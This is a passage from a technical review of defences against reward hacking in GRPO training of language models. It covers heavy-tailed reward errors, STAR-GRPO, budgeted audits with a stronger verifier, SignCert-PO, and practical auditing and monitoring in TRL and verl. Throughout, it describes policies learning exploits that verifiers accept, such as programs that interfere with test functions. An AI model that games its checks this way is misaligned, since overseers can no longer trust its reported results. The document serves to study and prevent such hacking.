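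For GRPO, they prove this from any starting point. The proof relies on a rollout's advantage never falling when its own reward rises. Median and Huber baselines also have that property, so there is little reason to expect a different outcome with them. In the language-model experiments, lowering the weight on the side reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another.

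To turn a hack's advantage negative, a method needs information other than the reward. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take it from inside the reward model. They treat hacking as a problem of wrong advantage signs, and in their toy example Dr. GRPO converges on exactly the answers whose signs are wrong. Their method multiplies each advantage A by

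1 − εd/|A|,

where d is the distance between the reward model's internal features for that answer and the group's average features, and ε sets the strength. This reduces the size of the advantage by εd, so an answer that looks unusual to the reward model loses more, and its sign reverses if εd is larger than |A|. On two standard tasks, summarisation and instruction following, the method beat Dr. GRPO and several other defences in most settings. A hack whose features resemble those of honest answers would lose little.

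### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A 2024 argument by Kwa and colleagues explains why extreme rewards seemed to be the main danger. They argued that the KL penalty, the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy, does not by itself prevent reward hacking when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size increases.

Suppose that scoring errors alone give the reference policy a reward above M with probability 1/M², and that the trained policy produces such answers with probability 1/√M instead. For M = 1,000,000, the trained policy does so once in 1,000 answers. Its expected reward rises by at least about 1,000, its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.02, and the other 999 answers are no better or worse than before. As M grows, the gain in reward grows without limit and the divergence shrinks to zero, so no KL penalty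 coefficient is large enough to prevent this exploitation.

If the errors are Gaussian, the probability of a reward above M falls roughly as exp(−M²/2). Moving a probability δ onto such answers then raises the divergence by about δM²/2 and the expected reward by about δM. For a fixed divergence, the gain in reward shrinks as M grows, so seeking out extreme errors stops being worthwhile.

This is the kind of hacking that bounded methods address best, because the argument depends on extremely large rewards. Clipping, GRPO's divisor and the bounded map all make a reward of a million worth little more than a reward of ten. For group-relative training, Li and colleagues give the loss of contrast, rather than heavy tails in general, as the reason for RoVR-GSPO. Other work has changed the penalty instead. Li and colleagues' *Multi-Reward Hacking* lists proposals that limit how often the policy visits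 each situation, compared with the reference policy, or that control the direction of the policy's updates.

In the LeetCode environment and *Countdown-Code*, a hack earns exactly what a correct answer earns, so the rewards have no heavy tail to remove. The KL penalty fails there because it is weak. Without a group divisor, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of a rewarded answer by exp(1/β), where β is the penalty's coefficient. At β = 0.01 this factor is about 10⁴³, so almost all of the optimal policy's answers would be rewarded even if the reference policy hacked once in a trillion attempts and never solved the problem. The LeetCode runs used an even smaller β of 0.001.

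### No direct test of robust baselines

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that gives the policy a loophole and compares a mean baseline with a median, trimmed or Huber one. The nearest studies each leave out something essential:

- *MC-GRPO* mentions that its median is less sensitive to occasional high rewards, but it tests the method on sampling noise in small groups.
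- RoVR-GSPO faced injected reward errors in saved batches, where the policy cannot respond to them.
- *STAR-GRPO* includes a pseudo-Huber fit and did reduce hacking, but its main experiments always combine the fit with paired scores for each rollout.
- Yao and colleagues compared whole algorithms, which differ in more than their baselines.

The missing experiment would start several runs from the same checkpoint in an environment with a known loophole, change only the baseline, and record the hack rate at every step. The calculations above predict nearly equal curves for leave-one-out baselines and a slightly earlier rise for a shared median in small groups. But they describe average updates before probability-ratio clipping. While hacks are rare, a median baseline leaves only positive advantages in a group, so GRPO's upper clipping limit applies to all of them. Clipping could slow the hack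 more than the median's stronger push speeds it up, but only a training run would show whether it does.

Recorded rewards alone are not enough to recognise a hack. Tian and colleagues prove that any distribution of recorded rewards could have come from honest rewards or from rewards that exploitation inflated by any chosen amount. A baseline computed only from these rewards therefore behaves the same way in both cases.

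## Adding a second source of evidence about the reward

Three methods from 2026 use evidence beyond the recorded rewards to tell inflated rewards from earned ones. STAR-GRPO scores every rollout twice, budgeted audits check some of the passing rollouts with a stronger verifier, and SignCert-PO uses the reward model's internal features. Each outperformed ordinary group-relative training in at least one experiment, but none can detect an error that its extra evidence shares with the reward.

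### What a single reward cannot reveal

Tian and colleagues prove that the same recorded rewards could all be honest or all be inflated. A detector that uses only those rewards therefore flags the same share of them, q, in either case. It wrongly flags a share q when all the rewards are honest and misses a share 1 − q when all are inflated, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

Example B, with one pass and seven failures, could come from either of two cases. In the first, the policy solves the prompt one time in eight and the verifier is perfect. In the second, the policy never solves the prompt, but one time in eight it writes an exploit that the verifier accepts. The number of passes in a group of eight has the same distribution in both cases, with exactly one pass in 39% of groups. Collecting more groups therefore doesn't help distinguish the cases, and neither does a median, a Huber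 centre or any other function of the rewards.

The proof assumes that nothing else is known about the reward. A known range is itself additional evidence. Clipping to that range can correct the 8.0 in Example A, but not a false 1 in Example B, because 1 lies within the range.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, reach a similar conclusion for training with automatic verifiers. They show that the information available during such training is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers a verifier accepts, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct answers. They propose checking the correctness of some answers and adding a correction to the update. This lowers the probability of accepted errors and raises that of correct answers, provided the correction is stronger than the effect of the verifier's reward.

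### STAR-GRPO: two scores for every rollout

STAR-GRPO trusts a reward less when a second score for the same rollout is much lower. The procedure is:

1. Score each rollout twice and subtract the second score from the first to get the disagreement D.
2. Standardise it as S = (D − m)/s, where m and s are the usual disagreement and its spread on trusted outputs.
3. Give the rollout the weight w = exp(−λ · max(0, S − q)), where q is the disagreement at which discounting starts and λ sets how fast the weight falls.
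4. Find the group's centre with a weighted pseudo-Huber fit, using one scale for the whole batch.
5. Map each reward's distance from the centre to a number φ between −1 and 1.
6. Set the advantage to A_i = w̄ · (w_i/ν) · φ_i, where w̄ is the group's average weight and ν is the root mean square of its weights.

In one experiment, m is 0, s is 0.1, q is 1.645 and λ is 2. If the first score is 0.8 and the second is 0.7, the rollout keeps its full weight. A second score of 0.6 lowers the weight to 0.49, and a second score of 0.4 to 0.009.

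The factor w̄ matters when every rollout in a group looks suspicious. Without w̄, only the relative weights would count, so the group would still produce an update of normal size. With w̄ included, halving all the weights halves all the advantages. The method also skips groups with too little total weight.

### Why the weight must come before normalisation

It would be simpler to compute GRPO's advantages first and then multiply each by its weight, but the suspicious reward would already have raised the mean and standard deviation. The table shows Example B with a weight of 0.01 for the pass and 1 for each failure.

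| Method | Advantage of the pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| GRPO, weights applied afterwards | 0.026 | −0.38 |
| Weighted mean and standard deviation, then weights | 0.26 | −0.038 |
| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.01 | at most 0.0014 below zero |

Applying the weights afterwards leaves the seven penalties unchanged. Using a weighted mean and standard deviation helps, but the weighted standard deviation shrinks as the weight of the pass falls, so dividing by it reverses much of the down-weighting. STAR-GRPO avoids this because φ cannot exceed 1, however small the scale is.

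The leftover penalties still favour the hack. Suppose the policy hacks with probability h and otherwise fails, and the second score identifies every hack perfectly. With a leave-one-out mean and no divisor, setting the hacks' advantages to zero after computing the baseline leaves failures with an average advantage of −h. This moves probability away from failures and towards hacking, the only alternative. The average update to the log-odds of hacking is h²(1 − h), compared with h(1 − h) when the hacks keep their advantages. A fraction h of the original update therefore remains, which is nine tenths when nine tenths of rollouts hack.

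Weighting before normalisation removes this push but cannot reverse it. In Example B, a hack with a small weight still has a small positive advantage, and Tian and colleagues note that nothing in their method would make every rollout in a fully hacked group less likely. The method is better at preventing a policy from learning a hack than at making it unlearn one.

### STAR-GRPO's two experiments

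In the experiment with the faulty interface, the reward model received the policy's token numbers directly, although its vocabulary assigns those numbers to different text. The second score came from the same reward model after the software converted the answer to ordinary text and encoded it properly. STAR-GRPO optimised this second score and used the disagreement between the two scores only for the weights. On validation prompts, the properly encoded score rose from 3.1 to 4.9, while the faulty score ended at −0.6.

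The weights seem to have contributed little to this. The average weight never fell below 0.98, and plain GRPO trained on the properly encoded score gained 3.2 points, compared with STAR-GRPO's 1.8. Plain GRPO's answers late in training were also much shorter, at about 370 tokens compared with 1,880. These results suggest that fixing the interface was enough, but they don't show that the weights did harm, because the two runs averaged the loss over tokens differently and each used one random seed.

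The medical experiment is a better test because both methods optimised the same reward. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a rubric. For STAR-GRPO, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied a second score without seeing the rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which played no part in training, then judged the results, scoring GRPO at 0.2706 and STAR-GRPO at 0.3174. The overclaim rate, the share of rubric criteria that the training judge credited but Claude did not, was 0.2464 for GRPO and 0.2204 for STAR-GRPO. The training judge scored STAR-GRPO slightly lower than GRPO, 0.549 against 0.564, as one would expect if STAR-GRPO exploited that judge less.

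This is encouraging, but each method had only one run, and about nine tenths of the overclaiming remained. Some of the gain may also come from a difference in how the runs treated failed calls to the judge. GRPO recorded a reward of zero for them, which adds false negatives to the group, while STAR-GRPO excluded them.

The method needs two scoring calls per rollout, which take little compute with a small reward model but a lot with a large judge. The interface experiment also used 1,000 separate prompts to measure normal disagreement. The method reduces an answer's weight only when the second score is lower than the first. A correct answer that the first scorer wrongly rejects therefore keeps its full weight and is still penalised. The method also gives less weight to good answers that the second scorer undervalues.

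Adding the second score to the reward would risk the drift described earlier, towards the easier reward. To prevent this, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li et al.) counts a second reward only when the policy has earned a trusted first one. With correctness as the first reward and brevity as the second, a Qwen3-4B model solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% when training added the two rewards together.

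### Budgeted audits with a stronger verifier

Often a reliable check exists but is too expensive to run on every rollout. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues study how to spend a limited number of such checks. Let a be the reward for passing the cheap verifier and b the reward for a well-formed answer that fails it. Their method, low-pass budgeted audits (LB), works as follows:

1. Count the passes in each group and sort the groups that have any, fewest passes first.
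2. In that order, run the stronger verifier on every pass in each group until it has checked a fixed share of the batch's passes.
3. If the next group would exceed the budget, check it with a probability that keeps the average cost on budget.
4. Change the reward of each caught hack from a to 2b − a.
5. Compute the advantages as usual.

Groups with few passes are audited first because GRPO gives a hack its largest advantage there, as the pass-count formula shows. In three groups of 16 with 1, 4 and 12 passes, all of them hacks, the hacks' advantages add up to 17.2. Checking every pass in the first two groups takes five checks, and reversing the advantages there brings the total to −3.7. If each group instead had the same chance of an audit, with five checks on average, the expected total would be 7.1, and training would still reinforce the hack.

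The group in Example B would be near the front of the queue. One check would determine whether its pass is genuine, and a genuine pass would keep its full advantage.

### Why a caught hack needs a reward below failure

Giving a caught hack the same reward as any other failure, b, doesn't discourage the hack when all the passes in a group are hacks. Every reward in the group then equals b, so every advantage is zero. The audit removes the push towards the hack in that group, but unaudited groups continue to reinforce it.

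The reward 2b − a is as far below b as a is above it, so it flips the sign of each advantage without changing its size. In the LeetCode environment a is 3.5 and b is 0.5, so the penalty is −2.5. In a group with four hacks and twelve failures, each hack's advantage changes from 1.68 to −1.68 and each failure's from −0.56 to 0.56.

This also shows how many groups random audits would need to cover. If they cover a random share p of such groups, the remaining push towards the hack is 1 − p of the original with b, and 1 − 2p with 2b − a. The push therefore disappears only at full coverage with b, but at half coverage with 2b − a. Even with 2b − a, auditing a random third of these groups still leaves a third of the push.

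Li and colleagues tested this in LeetCode, starting from the same checkpoint as the unprotected run described earlier. The table shows the share of hacks in the last ten of 40 steps. Rows with ranges cover three random seeds, and the other rows cover one.

| Passes checked | Reward for a caught hack | Late hack rate | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 0 |
| Eight random groups per step | b | 42.5% | 4,069 |
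| Eight lowest-pass groups per step | b | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| Eight lowest-pass groups per step | 2b − a | 0.04% | 1,779 |
| A third of passes, groups in random order | 2b − a | 36.3% to 51.7% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| A third of passes, lowest-pass groups first (LB) | 2b − a | 0% to 0.16% | 1,314 to 1,385 |

Both parts of the method are necessary here, since auditing the right groups failed with the weak penalty, and the strong penalty failed when groups were audited in random order. LB used about half as many checks as the random order because its budget is a share of the passes, and there were fewer passes once hacking stopped. On unseen problems, the models trained with random-order audits hacked in 49% to 62% of responses, compared with at most 0.3% for the LB models. Accuracy on those problems hardly differed.

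Requiring both verifiers to accept an answer is the same as checking every pass and giving caught hacks a reward of b. In three runs, this left hack rates of 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% late in training. Correct programs that interfered with the test function still earned full reward. Checking every pass and giving caught hacks a reward of 2b − a removed hacking in all three runs.

In Countdown-Code, where a is 1.2 and b is 0.2, LB reduced late hacking to 0.08% in the first run, compared with 50.1% for random-order audits. In each of three runs, LB's held-out accuracy was within about two points of that of a full audit with the same penalty, and LB used 28% as many checks.

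The budget still has to be large enough. When LB checked only 10% of passes in LeetCode, late hacking stayed at 40% and 45% in two runs, while checking 20% removed it. At the 10% budget, a much harsher penalty of −11.5 suppressed hacking for about 15 steps before hacking returned.

### Why large corrections saturate

Random audits can match a full audit on average if each caught hack receives a larger correction. If a share p of passes is checked, the reward for a caught hack becomes a + (c − a)/p, where a is the reward for an uncaught hack and c is the penalty a full audit would use. In Countdown-Code, with p = 28% and c = −0.8, a caught hack receives −5.94.

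This works when rewards are only centred, but not when they are also divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight contains four hacks and four failures, and the audit catches one hack.

| Rollouts | No audit | One hack caught, reward −5.94 | Every hack caught, reward −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught hacks | – | −2.42 | −0.94 |
| Uncaught hacks | 0.94 | 0.59 | – |
| Failures | −0.94 | 0.17 | 0.94 |

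Normalised advantages cannot fall below −2.47 here, and the caught hack is already almost at that limit. The three uncaught hacks still have higher advantages than the failures. Averaged over the number of hacks the audit catches, the total advantage on hacks is about zero, whereas a full audit makes it clearly negative.

When training used these enlarged corrections, late hacking was 19.1% with the standard deviation and 0.8% without it. But even without the standard deviation, held-out accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower than with LB in three runs. Another correction, which avoids saturation by rescaling the change in advantages for a whole audited group, also reduced hacking, but its accuracy was 8 to 11.5 points lower than with LB. Both corrections approximate a full audit, which did about as well as LB, so the loss in accuracy probably comes from the noise of random audits. Choosing which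 groups to audit by their number of passes recovered most of the lost accuracy in one run.

Li and colleagues also tried an adapted version of the correction that Moya and colleagues propose. Late hacking rose to 64.8%, possibly because the hackable reward continued to reinforce hacks. The original correction had made the policy collapse within one step, and its guarantees don't cover the adapted version, so this result is only weak evidence against the original.

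LB requires building a stronger verifier and running it once for each pass that is checked. In both environments, the stronger verifier was practical to run on every rollout, so LB's savings have not been tested where they would matter most. LB never checks failures, so it cannot recover correct answers that the weaker verifier rejects. It also has no effect on a group in which every rollout is a hack, because the rewards remain equal after the audit.

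### SignCert-PO: how easily an advantage changes sign

SignCert-PO, the feature-based method from the previous section, needs no second score. Ono and colleagues derive it by asking how much the reward model would have to change before a rollout's advantage changed sign. Many reward models convert an answer into a list of features h and compute the reward as v·h plus a constant, where v is a list of learned weights. With a group-mean baseline and no divisor, the advantage is

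A_i = v · (h_i − h̄),

where h̄ is the group's average feature list. Changing v by a vector of length δ can change A_i by at most δ·d_i, where d_i is the distance between h_i and h̄. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero, beyond which its sign flips, is therefore

Δ_i = |A_i| / d_i.

In these terms, the multiplier given earlier, 1 − εd/|A|, is 1 − ε/Δ_i. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 1, but their distances from the average are 2 and 10, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, their new advantages are 0.6 and −1. Training then reinforces the ordinary answer and suppresses the unusual one, although the reward model scored them equally.

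The user chooses what share of the batch should have its sign reversed, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, and the algorithm sets ε to match. For answers close to the group mean, this rule can turn a negligible difference in reward into a much larger difference in the opposite direction. With d = 2 and ε = 0.2, for example, an advantage of 0.05 becomes −0.35, while −0.05 becomes 0.35. Setting negative multipliers to zero would avoid this reversal, but it would also stop the method from suppressing suspicious answers.

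In the summarisation (TL;DR) and instruction-following (AlpacaFarm) tests, a stronger model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the percentage of answers that this model preferred to the reference answers. The other defences are an ensemble of reward models, a limit on unfamiliar responses, and a penalty for uncertain rewards.

| Task and model | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | Best other defence | SignCert-PO |
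|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The gains are largest for small reward models, which became inaccurate soonest. On AlpacaFarm, Dr. GRPO made both models worse than before reinforcement learning, and SignCert-PO prevented this. The 39-point gain for Pythia 1B comes mostly from preventing a late collapse. Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8% during training, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO, so stopping Dr. GRPO at its peak would have recovered most of the difference. But finding that peak requires a trustworthy score. The experiments also used the stronger model to choose every method's settings, including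 the share of reversed signs, and a real project would need a substitute for that model.

The method adds almost no computing time, because the reward model already produces the features. But it requires a reward model of this form, so it doesn't work with unit tests or with a judge that only returns a verdict. It still needs a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. When that penalty was very small, the true reward collapsed with SignCert-PO, as it did with Dr. GRPO.

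A sign can be stable but wrong. If the preference data consistently favoured long answers, the reward model could prefer them so strongly that no small change in v would alter the sign. SignCert-PO would then keep most of a long, bad answer's advantage.

### Errors that both sources share

Tian and colleagues also prove that no test based on disagreement between paired scores can detect an exploit that raises both scores by the same amount, because their difference does not change.

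Even partly shared errors remove much of the benefit of a second judge. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, requiring both to accept an answer lowers the false positive rate to 1%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the rate falls only to 5.5%.

Two sources are more likely to make the same errors when they fail for the same reasons. STAR-GRPO's interface experiment used the same reward model for both scores, so it could catch encoding errors but none of the model's own biases. Its medical experiment used judges from different developers, but they may still prefer the same writing styles, and the independent judge could too, since it is also a language model. When one source scores a program by reading it, running the program against hidden tests provides more independent evidence than a second reading would.

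Errors that both verifiers share matter more as training continues. Suppose 95% of hacks use a flaw that the stronger verifier detects and 5% use one that it misses. Audits penalise the first kind, but the second still earns the full reward for a pass and can spread as the first disappears. Li and colleagues assume their stronger verifier is reliable, and their runs lasted only 40 steps. An exploit that starts in 1% of rollouts or less spreads slowly at first, so such short runs could easily end before it became visible.

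## Testing a robust baseline before and during training

A team can learn most of what it needs to know about its reward errors before training. Regrading a few hundred rollouts shows what kinds of errors the scorer makes, and replaying saved groups shows how each baseline responds to them. Only training shows whether the policy ends up better, and that takes a lot of compute. Each run by Plesner and colleagues took about 64 GPU-hours.

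### Audit a sample of rollouts

The audit needs a trusted check, such as hidden tests or a person with a worked solution. The check can be slow, but it should not share the scorer's weaknesses, and it should accept every reference solution before anyone relies on it. Plesner and colleagues confirmed that their unit tests did this, but they caution that a finite test suite cannot prove a program correct on every input.

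Suppose the team checks 25 complete groups of eight and finds 10 wrong rewards among the 200. The estimated error rate p is 5%. Wilson's formula gives the 95% confidence interval, with n = 200 and z = 1.96:

( p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / (1 + z²/n).

The result is 2.7% to 9.0%, but this range is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose the ten errors fall in four groups, which contain four, three, two and one of them. Shuffling the errors among the 200 rollouts would put them in 8.5 groups on average, and in four or fewer less than once in 25,000 shuffles, so these errors are clustered. Shuffling only among rollouts with the same prompt type and true verdict would test whether prompt type or correctness explains the clustering.

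The intraclass correlation in this example is 0.26, so the 200 rollouts carry about as much information as 200/(1 + 7 × 0.26) = 71 independent ones. The interval widens to between 1.9% and 13%. If only the error rate matters, checking one rollout from each of 200 groups is more efficient, but that design cannot detect clustering.

The next step is to separate the two kinds of error by prompt type.

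| Prompts | Correct answers | Wrong answers | False positives | False negatives | Share of recorded passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4 | 60 | 8 (13%) | 0 | 67% |
| Other | 76 | 60 | 0 | 2 (2.6%) | 0% |
| All | 80 | 120 | 8 (6.7%) | 2 (2.5%) | 9% |

Two thirds of the passes on hard prompts are false, although the overall error rate is only 5%. The counts are small, so even if errors are independent, the false-positive rate on hard prompts could be anywhere from 7% to 24%. Finding no false positives among 60 wrong answers on other prompts only rules out rates above about 5% there. A second audit should therefore concentrate on passes from hard prompts.

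It also helps to rerun the original scorer on the ten mis-scored rollouts. If its scores change, the errors are at least partly random. If they stay the same, the errors are probably systematic.

### Replay saved groups offline

A replay applies several baselines to the same saved rewards and needs no GPU:

1. Save the raw rewards of a few thousand groups, before any clipping, and correct the errors that the audit found.
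2. Compute the centre, the divisor and all advantages for each candidate method.
3. Replace one, two and then half of the rewards in each group. Use errors like those in the audit, and add a worst case in which the worst answers get the highest reward the scorer can return.
4. Compare the advantages of the correctly scored rollouts before and after.

This table shows the worst case for Example A, where the lowest rewards are recorded as 8.0. Each cell gives the shift of the centre and then the number of correctly scored rollouts whose advantage changes sign.

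| Centre | One replaced | Two replaced | Four replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.99, 4 of 7 | 1.96, 4 of 6 | 3.88, 4 of 4 |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 0.10, 1 of 7 | 1.38, 4 of 6 | 3.90, 4 of 4 |
| Median | 0.10, 1 of 7 | 0.20, 2 of 6 | 3.95, 4 of 4 |
| Huber, c = 0.31 | 0.10, 1 of 7 | 0.21, 2 of 6 | 3.95, 4 of 4 |

With half the rewards replaced, every centre between 1.11 and 7.69 solves Huber's equation, so the centre the algorithm finds depends on where it starts. The table uses the median as the starting point.

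The remaining measurements depend mainly on the divisor. Retained contrast is the measure that Li and colleagues used in their own offline test.

| Method | Replaced | Growth of divisor | Contrast kept | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 1 | 10.9 times | 9% | 2.64 |
| | 2 | 14.1 times | 7% | 1.73 |
| | 4 | 16.0 times | 6% | 1.04 |
| Median and MAD | 1 | 1.0 times | 100% | 37.3 |
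| | 2 | 1.0 times | 100% | 36.8 |
| | 4 | 18.0 times | 6% | 1.08 |
| Huber centre and bounded map, κ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 times | 81% | 2.04 |
| | 2 | 1.5 times | 67% | 1.71 |
| | 4 | 2.5 times | 0.1% | 1.00 |

No single column is enough to judge a baseline. The median with the MAD looks perfect on contrast alone, but it gives the mis-scored rollout an advantage of 37. The largest advantage is also misleading by itself, because under GRPO it falls from 2.64 to 1.04 as the number of wrong rewards increases.

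The replay should also count the groups in which a divisor is close to zero, for example below 1% of the reward range, before any such divisor is replaced. With pass/fail rewards, groups of eight and a 10% solve rate, the standard deviation is zero in 43% of groups and the MAD is zero in 99.5%, so the MAD can be ruled out without a training run.

### Where the estimator goes in TRL and verl

Hugging Face's training library TRL and the open-source library verl, which began at ByteDance, both offer several divisors but no median, trimmed or Huber centre. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents the TRL options, and verl's source code lists 14 built-in estimators. The table shows the settings as of mid-2026.

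| Centre and divisor | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean, group standard deviation | `scale_rewards="group"` (default) | `grpo` |
| Group mean, no divisor | `scale_rewards="none"` | `grpo` with `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo=False` |
| Group mean, batch-wide standard deviation | `scale_rewards="batch"` | `reinforce_plus_plus_baseline` |
| Leave-one-out mean | separate RLOO trainer | `rloo` |
| Median, trimmed mean or Huber centre | override a method | register a function |

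In TRL, Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* hard-codes the group mean in the method `_generate_and_score_completions`, so using a different centre requires subclassing the trainer and overriding that method. Subtracting the group's median inside the reward function has no effect, because the trainer then subtracts the mean of the shifted rewards, which cancels the median. Clipping can be done inside the reward function.

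To add an estimator to verl, a team writes a function that takes the rewards, a mask of answer tokens and a group index, and registers it with the decorator `@register_adv_est("name")`. Wu's *How to Extend verl* describes an environment variable, `VERL_USE_EXTERNAL_MODULES`, that loads outside code. The guide uses it for inference and training engines, but it should also work for a module that registers an estimator. A third library, prime-rl, is simpler because its configuration file accepts the import path of any advantage function, as Prime Intellect's *bring your own algorithms* shows.

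Several details in the code matter for contaminated rewards:

- Both libraries compute the group standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator, so the largest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.47.
- TRL adds 0.0001 to the divisor and verl adds 0.000001. Both amounts are far too small to keep advantages moderate when the MAD is zero.
- TRL's batch-wide standard deviation uses raw rewards, so it includes differences in difficulty between prompts. If the policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time, the divisor is 0.5, while the spread around each prompt's own mean is 0.3.
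- A TRL reward function can return `None` when scoring fails, but if no other function scores that rollout, its reward becomes 0 and still enters the group mean.
- If filtering leaves one rollout in a group, verl's `grpo` and `rloo` subtract nothing, and the raw reward becomes the advantage.
- TRL's `normalize_then_sum` option and verl's `gdpo` normalise each reward component separately. A small length penalty then gets the same spread as correctness, and shrinking the penalty inside its reward function doesn't help. Lowering its weight in the configuration does.

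### Run matched training

A fair test needs at least four arms, with the old and the new baseline each used in training on clean and on contaminated rewards. Suppose the mean baseline reaches 84% with clean rewards and 81% with contaminated ones, while the new baseline reaches 86% and 84%. The new baseline leads by two points with clean rewards and three with contaminated ones, so only one point of its lead under contamination is extra robustness.

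An effect that small is hard to detect. The final scores of Plesner and colleagues' clean Qwen3 8B runs had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across four seeds. With that spread and five seeds per arm, a difference between two arms must exceed 1.9 points to be significant at the 5% level. The extra robustness, which is a difference between two differences, must exceed 2.5 points. The 20 runs needed to measure it would take about 1,280 GPU-hours, so it makes sense to start with a smaller model.

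The injected errors should match those found in the audit in rate, prompt type and clustering. For persistent errors, the code can use a hash of the prompt and final answer to decide whether to flip the verdict, so that a wrongly scored answer gets the same wrong reward every time. Drawing a new random flip each time would make the scorer's errors look less harmful than they are.

All arms should start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, number of rollouts and number of updates. Otherwise, the effects of differences in these settings can be mistaken for robustness.

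*MC-GRPO* generates G + 1 rollouts and trains on G. That is 50% more sampling at G = 2 but 12.5% more at G = 8, so extra data alone would also produce gains that shrink as groups grow. A fair comparison would either give the mean baseline the extra rollout and train it on all G + 1, or keep the original G rollouts and use a leave-one-out median for the new method.

**A different step size.** Hugging Face warns that without dividing by the standard deviation, the size of an update depends directly on the scale of the rewards. In Example B, removing this division cuts every advantage to a third. AdamW cancels much of a constant change in scale, but a penalty for leaving the reference policy and a cap on the gradient norm do not scale with the advantages. (TRL's default cap is 1.0, and its default penalty is zero.) Multiplying the new advantages by a constant can correct for this, if the constant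 gives them the same root mean square as the old ones on clean batches. Running the old baseline at half and twice its learning rate can also show whether either run does as well as the new baseline.

verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists three changes for Dr. GRPO: not dividing by the standard deviation, averaging the loss over tokens differently, and dropping the loss term for divergence from the reference policy. To test the effect of the divisor, a team should change only the first.

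In Plesner and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B runs, the better arm depends on whether the best or final checkpoints are compared. Clean training (two runs) peaked at 0.658 and ended at 0.505, while training with 10% of groups flipped (one run) peaked at 0.651 and ended at 0.542. Clean training therefore scored 0.7 points higher at the best checkpoints, but contaminated training was ahead by 3.7 points at the end. Evaluating an arm more often also gives it more chances of a lucky score. The team should set the evaluation steps before training and, if it must pick a checkpoint, use separate problems to pick it.

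Evaluation should use a check that does not contribute to the training reward, and it should cover enough problems. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the evaluation grew to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 problems and 2.2 with 500. Plesner and colleagues found that with 40% of groups flipped, the share of problems solved in one attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the share solved within 16 attempts matched the clean runs, so a team that reported only the second metric would have missed the damage.

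### Monitor the run

The most useful measurement during training is how often the trusted check rejects a recorded pass. In TRL, the check can be a second reward function with a weight of zero that returns `None` for rollouts outside the sample. The trainer then logs the check's average score without adding it to the reward. For verl, Wu lists hooks that run custom code after each sampling, training or validation step. If 5% of all passes are false, a sample of 50 passes has a 92% chance of containing at least one false pass.

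**Training reward rises while trusted accuracy falls.** Verma describes a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends first checking each reward component and the policy's behaviour. If the answers that the scorer passed but the trusted check rejected share a trick, changing the baseline will not help, and the team should stop the run, repair the scorer and restart from a checkpoint that predates the trick.

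**Advantages pile up at their bound.** With graded rewards, an advantage above about 2.35 in a group of eight usually means that one reward is much larger than the others. The fix is to inspect the raw rewards and clip them, or to use a bounded map if they have no natural range. With pass/fail rewards, a lone pass always has an advantage at the bound, so a pile-up may mean only that the prompts are hard. With a bounded map, the warning sign is a growing share of residuals beyond about twice κ, where the map is nearly flat. If the trusted check confirms those rewards, κ is too small.

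**Successes on hard prompts lose weight.** Detecting this requires a separate log for prompts with a solve rate below, say, 10%. The log should record the average advantage of passes that the trusted check confirmed, and how many of those passes reached the update. If either number falls while the solve rate stays the same, the method may be trimming rollouts out of the update or giving whole groups a weight near zero. Trimmed rollouts should go back into the update. If passes were discounted because some were false, auditing lone passes is better than discounting them.

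**More groups have no reward spread.** TRL logs the share of rollouts in tied groups as `frac_reward_zero_std`. It counts only exact ties, so it misses all-fail groups whose rewards differ by a tiny length penalty. Under batch-wide scaling, the code computes it from the whole batch's standard deviation, so it stays at zero however many groups tie. Logging all-pass and all-fail groups separately, based on correctness alone, is safer. A rise in all-pass groups should prompt an audit, because rollouts that all exploit the grader get the same rewards as rollouts that all solve the problem. A rise in all-fail groups together with shrinking answers suggests that a small reward term is dominating the updates. Removing the standard-deviation divisor or dropping the all-fail groups early can prevent this.

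**The gradient gets noisier.** verl's *Optimal Token Baseline (OTB)* describes estimates of the gradient's signal and noise that work with any estimator that supplies one extra quantity. The ratio of noise to signal is the figure to compare, because doubling every advantage quadruples both. If a new baseline doesn't lower this ratio on contaminated batches, it isn't reducing variance. When these estimates are unavailable, a substitute that takes little compute is the mean, spread, extremes and share of zeros of the advantages, which rLLM logs for each type of group.

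### What to try first

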